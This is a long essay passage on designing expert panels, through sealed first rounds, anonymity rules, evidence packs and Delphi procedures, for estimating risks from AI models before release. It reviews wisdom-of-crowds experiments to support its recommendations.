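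One panellist employed by the developer would not move the average very far. If nine others average 12% and the employee says 2%, the average of all ten is 11%. The employee could have more effect in discussion, because the others may defer to someone who knows the system from inside. Testing panellists on questions with known answers wouldn't solve the problem of bias, because an employee could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and still bias the one estimate that affects the company's release.

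I would therefore make developer staff witnesses. They could correct errors in the evidence pack and answer factual questions in writing, with every answer going to the whole panel, but they would give no estimates. They should not share their own probabilities until after the first round, to avoid anchoring the panel. EFSA has a similar category. Its *Minutes of the 23rd web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014) have a heading for "hearing experts", separate from the group's members.

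The panel needs declarations of interest from everyone else too. In a procedure described in a 2012 EFSA document, the head of the responsible unit determines whether a declared interest is a conflict, then decides with the panel's chair whether the expert may take part. For AI, declarations should cover shares, consultancy fees, recent or promised jobs, and agreements that give an evaluator access to a developer's models. Access agreements matter because a developer could replace an evaluator who criticizes it. State institutes also have interests, especially when the developer is a national champion.

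Excluding everyone who has an interest to declare might leave nobody who understands the model. Owning shares in the developer seems a good reason to exclude someone, but an access agreement may only need to be disclosed. The facilitator can also calculate the result with and without the panellists who have declared an interest, and publish both if they differ much.

### What goes into the evidence pack

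With a single pack for everyone, all the panellists know which version of the model they are judging, and a small institute can take part on more equal terms with a large one. But if everyone sees only the pack, any error in it becomes part of *r*. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with how to combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information.

Private evidence can be useful because its errors may be unrelated to those in the evidence pack. Suppose the developer's tests understate a model's hacking ability, and one overseer has run her own tests without this fault. Requiring her to rely only on the pack would exclude the panel's best information. But if she gives a higher estimate without explaining it, the others may take her for an alarmist.

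I think it is better to give every panellist a common pack and let her also use the evidence her own body holds privately. Each panellist would say in her rationale what kind of private evidence she used and how far it moved her estimate. If she can't disclose the details, she could give one estimate based on the pack alone and another based on everything she knows, so the facilitator can see the difference. Giving two estimates takes more time, and the first may anchor the second. Evaluators who need a developer's approval to publish might also need it to brief a panel, so the overseers should negotiate those permissions before they choose the panellists.

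The evidence pack can anchor panellists' judgments. Hemming and colleagues left out past data and trends unless these were public and necessary to clarify a question. An AI panel will need more background, but the first-round pack can still leave out the developer's risk estimate and any verdict another overseer has reached. Some panellists will have read these already, and the facilitator can ask them to say so.

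For every test, the pack should list the model version, the safeguards in force, the token budget, the number of runs, who designed the test and who ran it. It should include tests that failed or that nobody carried out, because panellists may otherwise assume that missing results were favourable. Past frequencies help people avoid wild guesses, but a single baseline, such as the 25% in SaferAI's pilot, can draw everyone's estimates towards it. Where several reasonable baselines exist, the pack can give them all with their sources.

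If the overseers have money to spare, a second set of tests by a different team may help more than extra panellists. Going from five panellists to ten at *r* = 0.5 raises the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.67 to 1.82. Keeping five and lowering *r* to 0.3 raises it to 2.27.

### Practice questions with known answers

Before the real questions, panellists can answer some questions whose answers the facilitator already knows. Burgman and colleagues suggest taking these from unpublished results, earlier cases or data from other places, and making them resemble the real questions. They also report that only one of 124 participants refused to let them use the estimates. Soares and colleagues warn that suitable questions can be hard to find. The studies listed by Cooke and colleagues typically used 8 to 15 such questions.

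An AI panel could practise on unpublished results from older models, such as how many times in 50 runs a model completed a particular attack. Overseers who took part in those tests would have to skip the questions about them. Panellists would learn the format and might discover that their ranges are too narrow. If someone gives ten 80% ranges and only three contain the true value, she should give wider ones. Six out of ten would be only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated person gets six or fewer about 12% of the time.

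The answers also show whether panellists tend to err on the same side, which gives the facilitator a rough estimate of *r* for this panel. Some methods use the scores to weight the final estimates.

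## Collecting the first estimates privately

After reading the evidence pack, each panellist sends the facilitator her estimates without knowing what anyone else thinks. The evidence for starting privately comes mainly from experiments in which students and online volunteers estimated things like the length of a border or the number of sweets in a jar. None of those experiments involved AI overseers, who know far more about their subject and have more reason to care what their fellow panellists think of them.

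### What seeing other people's numbers does

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's latest average for two, and a chart of everyone's earlier estimates for the other two.

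Lorenz and colleagues found that when students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate became at most slightly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. To measure this, the researchers counted the estimates above and below the truth and took the smaller number, so a group of 12 scored 6 if the truth lay in the middle and 0 if everyone had erred on the same side. Groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower than groups that did not, yet their members became more confident.

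Even the slight gain in accuracy may be due to the particular questions asked. Most students guessed too low, while a few enormous guesses pushed the ordinary average far too high. On the murder question, the true number was 198, the median first guess was 170 and the average was 838. Students who saw the average therefore moved their guesses up, which happened to be the right direction.

The students had good reason to follow one another, since doing so typically gave them better answers. The spread of their answers fell a great deal while the group's error hardly changed, and the formula for the error of an average implies that the members' own errors must then have fallen, though combining their answers now added much less accuracy.

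Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence could improve a group's average. They recruited people online in groups of 40 and had everyone answer each question three times. In 13 of the groups, each member saw the average answer of four others, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's first answers varied), with improvement in 12 of the 13 groups. In eight control groups, whose members revised their answers alone, the error barely changed.

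Becker and colleagues arranged another 13 groups as a star, with one randomly chosen person in the centre. That person saw the average of the other 39 people's answers, and the others saw only the central person's answer. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the opposite side. It was on the same side as the truth for 30 of 57 estimates, which is close to chance. A person's accuracy on one kind of question was also almost useless for predicting their accuracy on another.

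A committee in which the institute that ran the tests speaks first is much like a star network, where one central member influences everyone else. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, since the institute may well be more accurate than a random volunteer. But when the institute is wrong, it can mislead the whole committee.

In Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2020), people chose between two answers to questions about art, history, geometry and similar subjects. Some groups answered independently, while in others people answered in turn and could see the earlier votes. Eight laboratory sessions each included 25 questions that most people got right by themselves. On these, the majority was correct 179 times out of 200 when people answered independently and 160 times when they answered in turn. Independent voting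 did better in seven sessions and tied in the other.

Individual votes nevertheless became more accurate on average when people could see earlier ones, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute (EUI). A simple calculation shows how individual votes can become more accurate while the majority becomes less so. Suppose eleven panellists answer a yes-or-no question, and each would be right 60% of the time on her own. If they vote independently, the majority is right 75% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each follows her own view unless one answer is already ahead by two or more votes, in which case she votes for that answer. Individual votes are now right 66% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 69% of the time, because 16% of the time the first two voters agree on the wrong answer and everyone after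 them follows.

Adding more voters may not correct early mistakes. EUI reports that in online groups of 100, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never overturned an early wrong majority on a difficult one.

Answering in turn sometimes helped on questions that most people got wrong by themselves. Seeing earlier votes raised the share of correct majorities from 35% to 57.5% in the laboratory and from 9% to 30% in the groups of 100. It did not raise the share in online groups of 15, and the laboratory result could be due to chance, because the sessions included only five such questions. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may have led later people to notice something they would otherwise have missed. An overseer who has found a flaw in a popular test could similarly alert a panel to it, but she can do this just as well after everyone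 has submitted a private estimate.

### Why the experiments seem to conflict

Seeing other people's numbers narrows the spread of estimates in all of these experiments, but the effect on the average depends on who changes their estimate. Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 20%, and three overseers start with estimates of 18%, 22% and 50%, which average 30%.

| Who moves | New estimates | New average |
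|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 24%, 26%, 40% | 30% |
| Only the overseer at 50% moves halfway to the average | 18%, 22%, 40% | 26.7% |
| The other two move halfway to 50% | 34%, 36%, 50% | 40% |

The estimates end up closer together in every row. The top and bottom rows have the same spread, but the average is 10 points too high in one and 20 points too high in the other, so a chair who saw only the spread could not tell which average was further off.

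The groups in which everyone had equal influence resembled the middle row. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors revised their answers more, presumably because they were less sure. In the star network, nearly everyone moved towards one person's answer, as in the bottom row. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that influence helps if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

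In a review, Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation, the degree to which influence is concentrated in a few people, as the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this is incomplete. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total, and described the group's estimate after influence as a weighted average:

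group estimate = *ω* × (influential person's first estimate) + (1 − *ω*) × (average of all first estimates)

*ω* ranges from 0, where everyone has an equal say, to 1, where one person decides. Almaatouq and colleagues found that concentrated influence tended to do harm when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre. It tended to help when a few people had made enormous guesses, because those guesses distort a plain average and an influential person chosen at random probably didn't make one.

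AI panels may well get such lopsided estimates for numbers of attackers and amounts of money, where the experts in SaferAI's larger study disagreed most. But a facilitator can reduce the effect of an enormous guess by taking the median, without anyone having to speak first. Almaatouq and colleagues' result is therefore a weak argument for giving a chair more influence over a panel.

According to more recent work, it also matters what people exchange. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 500 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in online groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had an error of 0.72 on a normalised scale, against 1.18 for the average of the members' private answers. Groups that broke the question into parts and estimated each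 one did better than groups that mostly swapped their initial numbers.

That was only a correlation, but a second study with 240 people tested it directly. Groups told to break the problem down outperformed groups told to combine their initial guesses. Everyone in the first study had answered alone beforehand, so its results are not evidence against collecting first estimates privately. They suggest that an overseer's reasons may be more useful to the panel than her estimate.

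### Running a sealed round

The facilitator sets a deadline, and each panellist submits a low figure, a high figure and a best estimate for every question, with a written rationale. Nobody sees anyone else's answers until all are in. The evidence pack leaves out developers' risk estimates and earlier verdicts, which could anchor the panellists. American drug regulators similarly have their expert advisory committees vote simultaneously.

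Panellists should answer all the questions before they see feedback on any. Otherwise the discussion of one question can influence the estimates for the next, as may have happened in SaferAI's pilot. Answering all the questions first makes the first round longer, and some panellists may tire, but the facilitator can let them spread the work over several days.

During those days the panellists should not discuss the model with one another or publish opinions about it. Overseers who discover an urgent danger would need an exception, because warning the public matters more than keeping the first estimates independent. The facilitator can then record who had seen the warning before answering. Panellists should send questions about the wording to the facilitator, who sends the reply to everyone without naming the person who asked. She may have to rephrase a question that reveals what the panellist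 thinks of the test, such as "Why did the testers leave out the security staff?"

A panel also needs a rule for late answers. If the facilitator waits for everyone, one slow institute can delay a decision that the developer needs within days. If she opens the other answers first, a late estimate can still be as independent as the rest, provided the late panellist has not seen or been told any of them. The facilitator should leave the estimate of anyone who has seen the results out of the first-round figures.

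The rationale should state which evidence moved the panellist most, what she assumed where the question was unclear, and what would change her mind. It also helps the facilitator catch mistakes. One student in Zurich gave answers about 1,000 times larger than the next highest, apparently after confusing metres with kilometres. The facilitator should check all the rationales for such errors before circulating anything. If the facilitator queries only the highest and lowest estimates, the panellists who gave them will guess that they are far from the others. It is better to send every panellist a short note on how the facilitator has understood her answer and ask her to confirm it.

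A panellist should also be free to say that she doesn't know. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in a laboratory version of Delphi, most of the learning came from people willing to admit they were undecided. When asked for the probability of an event, an overseer can express uncertainty by giving a wide range, and she shouldn't have to defend a precise figure she doesn't believe.

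Rewards might affect how much people copy, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found that people who earned rewards for their own accuracy conformed more, and their groups did worse. In Frey and van de Rijt's online experiment, earlier votes swayed people less when rewards were purely individual. Panellists have no numbers to copy in a sealed round, so rewards could affect copying only after it.

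Whoever collects the answers must not work for the developer or for any overseer on the panel. If rival governments can't agree on such a person, the panellists can use a cryptographic commitment. Each one puts her estimates and a long random string into a file, then publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The random string prevents others from working out an estimate by computing the fingerprint of every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Once all the fingerprints are published, everyone releases their files, and anyone can check that they match. This method stops panellists from copying each other's estimates, but it can't stop two overseers from agreeing on a number beforehand, and it reveals who gave which estimate as soon as the files are released.

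Agreement in a sealed round is also easier to interpret than agreement in a meeting. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) use simulations and mathematical arguments to show when people who agree are more likely to be accurate, assuming their estimates are independent and unbiased. A sealed round helps keep the estimates independent, but it can't remove errors the panellists already share.

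### Recognising one another in a small panel

Panellists who later see each other's rationales may be able to work out who wrote them. In a panel of five, a random guess about who gave another member's estimate is right one time in four, and real guesses will be much better. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's survey on the use of its model, so a rationale with the same criticism would suggest that METR's panellist wrote it. A panellist who describes how the Zero Energy network behaved during testing probably works for AISI. Panellists can recognise others by their writing style and familiar phrases.

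Even if panellists can recognise one another's estimates, the sealed round still prevents anyone from copying an estimate before giving her own. But a panellist who expects the others to identify her may shade her first estimate towards what a powerful institute wants to hear. In later rounds, people may give a number more weight because they know whose it is. Hiding names doesn't remove influence entirely. The experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial influence even though the participants were anonymous and saw very little about one another.

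The facilitator could rewrite the rationales in a uniform style, but she may change their meaning, and every panellist would then read the same mistake. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in a preprint, *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds while seeing one another's earlier estimates. In some groups, they changed each estimate by a random amount of up to 5 units, separately for every reader. In others, they changed the estimate before sharing it, so all the readers received the same wrong number.

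Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature. When averaged over a group of *N*, shared errors have *N* − 1 times the variance of separate ones, or three times in a group of four, because separate errors partly cancel. A facilitator can reduce the risk by letting each author approve the rewritten version, which adds a day or two. She could also list the reasons without saying which estimate each came with, though panellists would then find it harder to see why someone gave a very high figure.

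Private evidence is the hardest problem, because an overseer who removes every detail that could identify her may have to leave out the results that justify her estimate. Sometimes she can get the developer's permission to add those results to the evidence pack before the round begins, so that any panellist could cite them, but the panel then loses some of its independence.

A larger panel makes it harder to tell who gave which estimate. If five overseers each nominate one person and seven outside experts join them, a panellist who guesses at random who gave another panellist's estimate will be right only one time in eleven. But the panel would have to find seven people with enough knowledge and the necessary clearances, and governments may feel less bound by a result if their own institutes contributed less than half of the estimates. Having each overseer nominate two or three people is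 easier, but colleagues from one institute tend to share errors, and the other panellists may still recognise which institute an estimate came from.

On a panel of four or five well-known bodies, members may recognise each other's estimates, so the facilitator should not promise anonymity. She can promise that nobody will see an estimate before the deadline and that she won't reveal who wrote it during the process. Panellists can then take the risk of being recognised into account when they write.

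### What anonymity costs in accountability

A public body that helps decide whether a model is safe should normally have to explain its judgment. If the estimates are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the lowest came from an evaluator who depends on the developer for access. Nobody can find out which overseer has repeatedly been too optimistic, and panellists who know this may take less care. A government that funds an institute may also object to paying for opinions it can't trace.

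The usual reply to the objection that anonymity removes accountability is that the facilitator can keep a full record and release the names and estimates later, for example a year after the verdict. Panellists would be anonymous while they influence one another and accountable afterwards. This loses some of the benefit of anonymity, since a panellist who expects her government or a newspaper to read her figures next year may adjust them now. A longer delay reduces that pressure but makes the information less useful, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the record is released.

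Releasing names also conflicts with a promise by the overseers not to ask their nominees what figures they gave, since the overseers could then read those figures. One compromise is to publish all the first-round estimates and rationales with code numbers in place of names soon after the verdict, once the facilitator has removed confidential details. Each panellist would keep the same number across panels, so outsiders could check how well calibrated "panellist 4" was on questions that have since been answered, without knowing her name. Over several panels they might still work out who she is, especially if an institute takes part in only some of them.

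The overseers should choose between codes, delayed names and full secrecy before anyone submits an estimate, and the same rule should apply to every panellist. If they could decide later, panellists whose estimates turned out well would have a reason to ask for publication, and those who were badly wrong would have a reason to resist it. State institutes may have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so the facilitator needs legal advice in each country before she promises secrecy.

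## Running a Delphi

After the first sealed round, a Delphi depends on the summary that the facilitator sends the panellists before they answer again. The summary helps if they learn something from it, but it may just move their estimates closer together.

### The steps, with an example

The first questionnaire in a classical Delphi asks panellists to name the issues they think important, and the facilitator turns their answers into a single list of numerical questions (Rowe and Wright, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, 2001). Most later Delphis skip this stage and start with fixed questions. Overseers of AI might want to keep it, because panellists who can only answer fixed questions cannot point out that the facilitator has missed the most likely route to harm. Testing the questions on a few people first takes less work. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) did this at a roundtable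 in Brussels before sending questionnaires on European AI policy to 29 experts.

Suppose seven panellists estimate in how many of 50 runs Model X will complete the whole Zero Energy attack with its safeguards on. Their best estimates might change like this.

| Round | Best estimates, lowest to highest | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 28, 35 | 6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 12, 15, 15, 28, 30 | 15 | 15 |
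| 3 | 2, 3, 12, 14, 16, 28, 30 | 14 | 15 |

After round one, the facilitator checks the rationales for misreadings, works out the median estimate and sorts the reasons. The five panellists with low estimates point out that the safeguards blocked nearly every harmful request in the developer's tests. The other two write that those tests used single requests, and that the safeguards may miss an attack split into many innocent-looking steps. The facilitator sends each panellist both arguments, the spread of estimates and a reminder of their own answer.

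In round two, three panellists accept the point about small steps and raise their estimates a lot. The one who said 3 keeps that estimate and writes that the safeguards also monitor whole sessions. The facilitator sends this argument to the panel before round three, but hardly anyone changes their answer. The facilitator stops there and reports the final estimates, which still range from 2 to 30.

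The panellists in this example still disagree about whether the monitoring covers whole sessions, a factual question that the developer's staff could probably have answered between rounds. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, describe a similar failure in a Delphi on economic growth. Most participants thought that support for higher education helped growth, while a small minority thought it did harm. Green and colleagues say the panel should have settled this from the research literature. They also warn that if a group's members are misinformed, a Delphi will only make them more confident.

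### What to send back

The simplest feedback is the panel's median or average. According to Rowe and Wright, groups that received feedback in experiments did no better, or even worse, than groups whose members just answered the same questions again. Most of these experiments supplied only averages, which show a panellist that she is far from the others but not why. If she then changes her answer, she is probably deferring to the majority, which the anonymity of a Delphi should prevent.

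A histogram shows how many panellists chose each range of values. In the example, it would show five low estimates and two high ones, whereas the median of 6 gives no sign of the high ones. Someone who gave a high estimate would also see that she is not alone. But a histogram gives no reasons either, and it shows everyone which side has the majority. The Zurich students who saw a chart of everyone's earlier estimates moved closer together but became little more accurate.

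There is better evidence for showing panellists each other's reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's averages, gave others only the panellists' reasons, and had a third set answer again with no feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts than the other two sets, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, while the others made larger changes that tended not to. A 1974 experiment also found that giving panellists both reasons and averages can produce more accurate judgments than giving them averages alone.

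Classical Delphis ask for reasons only from panellists whose estimates fall in the lowest or highest quarter, which in the example means those who said 1 and 35. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, because people with similar estimates may have different grounds for them. Two overseers might both say 15, one because she distrusts the safeguards and the other because she thinks the model is weak at moving between machines. If the developer then improves the safeguards, only the first should lower her estimate. Asking only dissenters also gives them extra work, which they might avoid by moving their estimates towards the middle.

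The facilitator can distort this feedback without meaning to. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) points out that facilitators' framing affects how the panel sees its own views. If she writes that "most panellists trust the safeguards, although some raised concerns", she makes the concerns sound like the exception. She could instead list every distinct argument once, in random order, without saying how many people made it. With about a dozen panellists, she can also attach the full rationales so anyone can check her summary.

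Rowe and Wright recommend sending panellists both the average estimate and the reasons. Given their own experiment, a panel overseeing AI might do better to receive only the reasons before round two, and the numbers before round three. Panellists would then have to judge the arguments before they knew what the majority thought. The facilitator would need to remove figures from the rationales. She would also have to catch misread questions herself, because panellists would not have the other estimates to alert them to a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this order on overseers of AI.

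### Accuracy or only agreement

Norman Dalkey, one of the RAND researchers who developed the method, ran experiments in the 1960s on questions with known answers. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey 1968) reports that in most cases the spread of estimates fell from round to round. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey 1969) describes ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate "more often than not", though on some questions the second round made them less accurate. Discussion in person more often made the estimates worse.

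Dalkey also found that, in the first round, groups whose answers were more spread out made larger errors on average, and the relationship was roughly linear. The spread of sealed estimates is therefore a rough guide to how wrong a panel may be. Feedback shrinks the spread whether or not the estimates improve, so a panel that publishes only its final range will look more certain than it should. It should publish the first-round range as well.

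Rowe and Wright reviewed the published experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Some experiments compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, whose members never interact and whose estimates the researchers average. Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 of these studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary meetings, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

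If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, 14 decisive studies would split at least 12 to 2 in Delphi's favour only about 0.6% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. But the count doesn't show how much accuracy improved, and the studies used different methods. A statistical group is also much like a Delphi that stops after round one, so its members may never reconsider their answers. Some of Delphi's lead could therefore come from thinking about the question twice, which would fit the experiments in which people did as well or better without feedback.

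Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for RAND, where Delphi was developed, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and should be replaced by more rigorous questionnaires. Most of the experiments Rowe and Wright discuss came later, and the overall record is better than Sackman's verdict implies. Yet Rowe and Wright share part of his concern. Laboratory studies usually use students, give only averages as feedback and run few rounds, so their results, good or bad, are weak evidence of how a panel of specialists who exchange reasons would perform.

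### Do better-informed panellists hold firm?

The main theory of why a Delphi should improve accuracy is that panellists who know more keep their estimates, while those who know less move towards the group. The theory starts from Dalkey's point that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panellists are, because everyone on the opposite side of the median from the truth is further away.

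Suppose testers later find that Model X completes the attack in 20 of the 50 runs. The first-round median of 6 was 14 too low, and the panellists who said 1, 3 and 4 were even further off. If those three feel unsure and move halfway to the median while the others keep their estimates, the average rises from 12.3 to 13, slightly closer to 20. If instead the panellists who said 28 and 35 lose confidence and move halfway to the median, the average falls to 8.6.

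In both cases the median is still 6. It can change only if the middle panellist moves or someone else crosses it, and panellists who move part of the way towards it do neither. In the table, the median rose to 15 because an argument persuaded the middle panellist to move from 6 to 15 and another to move from 9 to 15. So when a panel uses the median as both its feedback and its result, the result can improve only if panellists do more than drift towards the middle.

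The evidence for the theory is mixed. Dalkey found that the size of students' revisions depended on how far their first answers were from the group's median and from the true answer. The students couldn't see the true answer, so it could affect their revisions only through what they knew. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright cite, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. In a 1983 study, students forecast the point spreads of college football games, and Delphi helped more with a game they knew more about.

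These results suggest that the rounds help only if someone on the panel knows something about the question. They don't show that averages are enough to separate informed panellists from uninformed ones. If they were, Rowe and Wright's panellists should have improved more when they received only averages.

Overseers may also hold firm for reasons unrelated to knowledge, for example because they are overconfident or because their institute has publicly called a model safe. No panellist has had much chance to learn from past errors in judging the risk of catastrophe, so there may be no well-informed minority for the others to move towards. A Delphi is more likely to help when the panel estimates the number of successful runs in a particular test, because a panellist who has run similar tests knows more than the others.

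Dalkey also found that students' ratings of their own competence on a question, when combined, gave a meaningful indication of how accurate the group's answer would be. In the Australian workshops, ratings were a poor guide to who was most accurate, but Dalkey used them to compare questions, so the two findings are consistent. An AI panel could collect such ratings in round one and mark the answers that hardly anyone felt competent to give.

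### A Delphi on 24 risks from AI

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries, holding one round a month from September to November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included AI safety specialists from the British and Korean state institutes, so some overseers' staff have already taken part in a Delphi as individuals.

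The study covered 24 types of risk, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For every risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. They also rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk.

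Between rounds, the experts received histograms, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments written by a language model. They clearly read this material, because several wrote replies, including one who complained that other experts overlooked how often users provoke toxic content themselves. When the experts returned, the questionnaire already contained their earlier answers. This saves time, but it also makes leaving an answer alone the easiest choice, so experts may have kept an answer because it was easy as much as because they still believed it.

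On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes, and gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. The paper's text doesn't report how far ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell what the second and third rounds contributed, but anyone could calculate the movement from the data Saeri and colleagues have published.

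Much disagreement remained. For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a panel as agreeing on an item if at least 90% of its ratings were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it. (The required majority is over 60% in the main text but over 50% in the supplement.) Experts agreed on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

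The rule may explain some of that difference. If the median is at either end of a five-point scale, more than half of the ratings must match it, so the item automatically passes the 50% test. A median of 3 can occur when only a quarter of people chose 3. But the 90% test is easier to pass in the middle of the scale, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to a median of 3, while only 4 and 5 count as close to a median of 5.

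Saeri and colleagues applied no such rule to the experts' estimates of the probability of harm, which differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. The researchers describe the disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual and the disagreement about responsibility as largely about values. More evidence might settle the first, but another round of estimates is unlikely to settle the second.

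The researchers are cautious about the panel's probabilities. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each expert rated only their own areas. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the 24 probabilities should not be combined into one, because the risks overlap.

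The severity scale also causes problems. A loss of $50 billion has no place on it, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion. Some harms at the same level are hard to compare. The authors say that a permanent authoritarian regime, which they placed alongside a million deaths, might belong with a hundred million. Experts could also have different kinds of harm in mind, so that one might expect ordinary cybercrime to pass $100 billion while another imagines a single disaster. The more detailed question about Model X avoids this ambiguity by specifying one attack and one sum of money.

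### When to stop

Most Delphis stop when the panellists agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) used agreement, stopping once the middle half of the ratings covered no more than one point and the standard deviation was at most 1.5.

Requiring the estimates to be close together before the Delphi can end is risky for a safety panel. The facilitator has to keep going back to the people who disagree, and some of them will give in because they are tired of being asked. Rowe and Wright say it is a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus when panellists have real grounds for differing.

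Under a stability rule, the facilitator stops when the panellists' answers stop changing, even if they still disagree. Suppose six panellists estimate the probability of a serious attack at 5%, 6%, 7%, 30%, 32% and 35%, and give the same answers a round later. Another round would gain nothing. The average is about 19%, which none of them believes, so a government needs to know that the panel has split into two camps and why.

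A panel of twelve might stop after a round in which the median moved by less than a tenth of its value and no more than two people changed their estimates by more than a fifth. The second condition matters because the median can stay stable while individual estimates move a long way in opposite directions. Relative changes suit rare events better than percentage points, since going from 0.5% to 1% is only half a point but doubles the estimated risk. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, and the overseers should fix them before the first round so that nobody can stop the process when the median suits them.

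A Delphi should also have a maximum number of rounds. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which estimates improved up to the fourth round, and another in which they improved up to the third and then got worse. Based on this limited evidence, they suggest that three rounds with fixed questions are generally enough.

Panellists also drop out with each extra round. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. In the study on European AI policy, which had only two rounds, each question ended up with 21 or 22 answers from a panel of 29. A panel of twelve that lost members at these rates would end with nine or ten.

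Losing panellists does more harm if those who leave think differently from those who stay. Suppose ten panellists give estimates of 5%, 5%, 8%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and the three highest then drop out because they feel ignored. The average falls from 16.3% to 8.3% and the range shrinks from 35 points to 7, though no one has changed their mind. Rowe and Wright note that accuracy would improve if the worst panellists left, but those who leave may only be the busiest or the least patient.

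The facilitator should measure changes between rounds only among people who answered both. She can keep the last estimate of anyone who leaves, and publish the result with and without those estimates. Asking people why they are leaving also helps. Losing a panellist who has no time matters little, but one who leaves because she thinks the summaries misrepresent her has found a fault in the procedure.

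### Fitting a Delphi into a release schedule

Saeri and colleagues took about a month for each round. A developer that plans to release a model within weeks won't wait three months for a verdict, and may have changed the model by then. For emergencies, public health researchers have developed a faster Delphi that can produce results within three weeks.

An AI panel could complete three rounds in 15 working days if the questions and the evidence pack are ready. It could allow five days for the first round, three for each later round and two for each summary in between. Two days is tight if panellists also have to approve the facilitator's wording of their reasons. The overseers could save time by starting on a near-final version of the model, but they would have to ask again about anything the developer then changed.

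Real-time Delphi is faster because it has no separate rounds. Each panellist answers on a website and then sees the group's current median, the range of the middle half of the estimates and the reasons given so far. Panellists can keep changing their answers until the facilitator closes the site. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease, who presented the method in 2006, thought that a small group with laptops in one room might finish in about 20 minutes. Green and colleagues called it promising in 2007 but noted that nobody had yet evaluated it. Later comparisons found that it gave similar results to Delphis with rounds, though both may be equally inaccurate.

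The speed has drawbacks for overseers. A panellist who sees the others' answers to one question before she reaches the next no longer gives independent estimates. The first few people to log in also have an outsized influence, because at first their answers alone determine the group's median. Some of these websites flag anyone whose estimate is outside the middle half of the group's and ask her for further reasons, which also makes it easier to conform.

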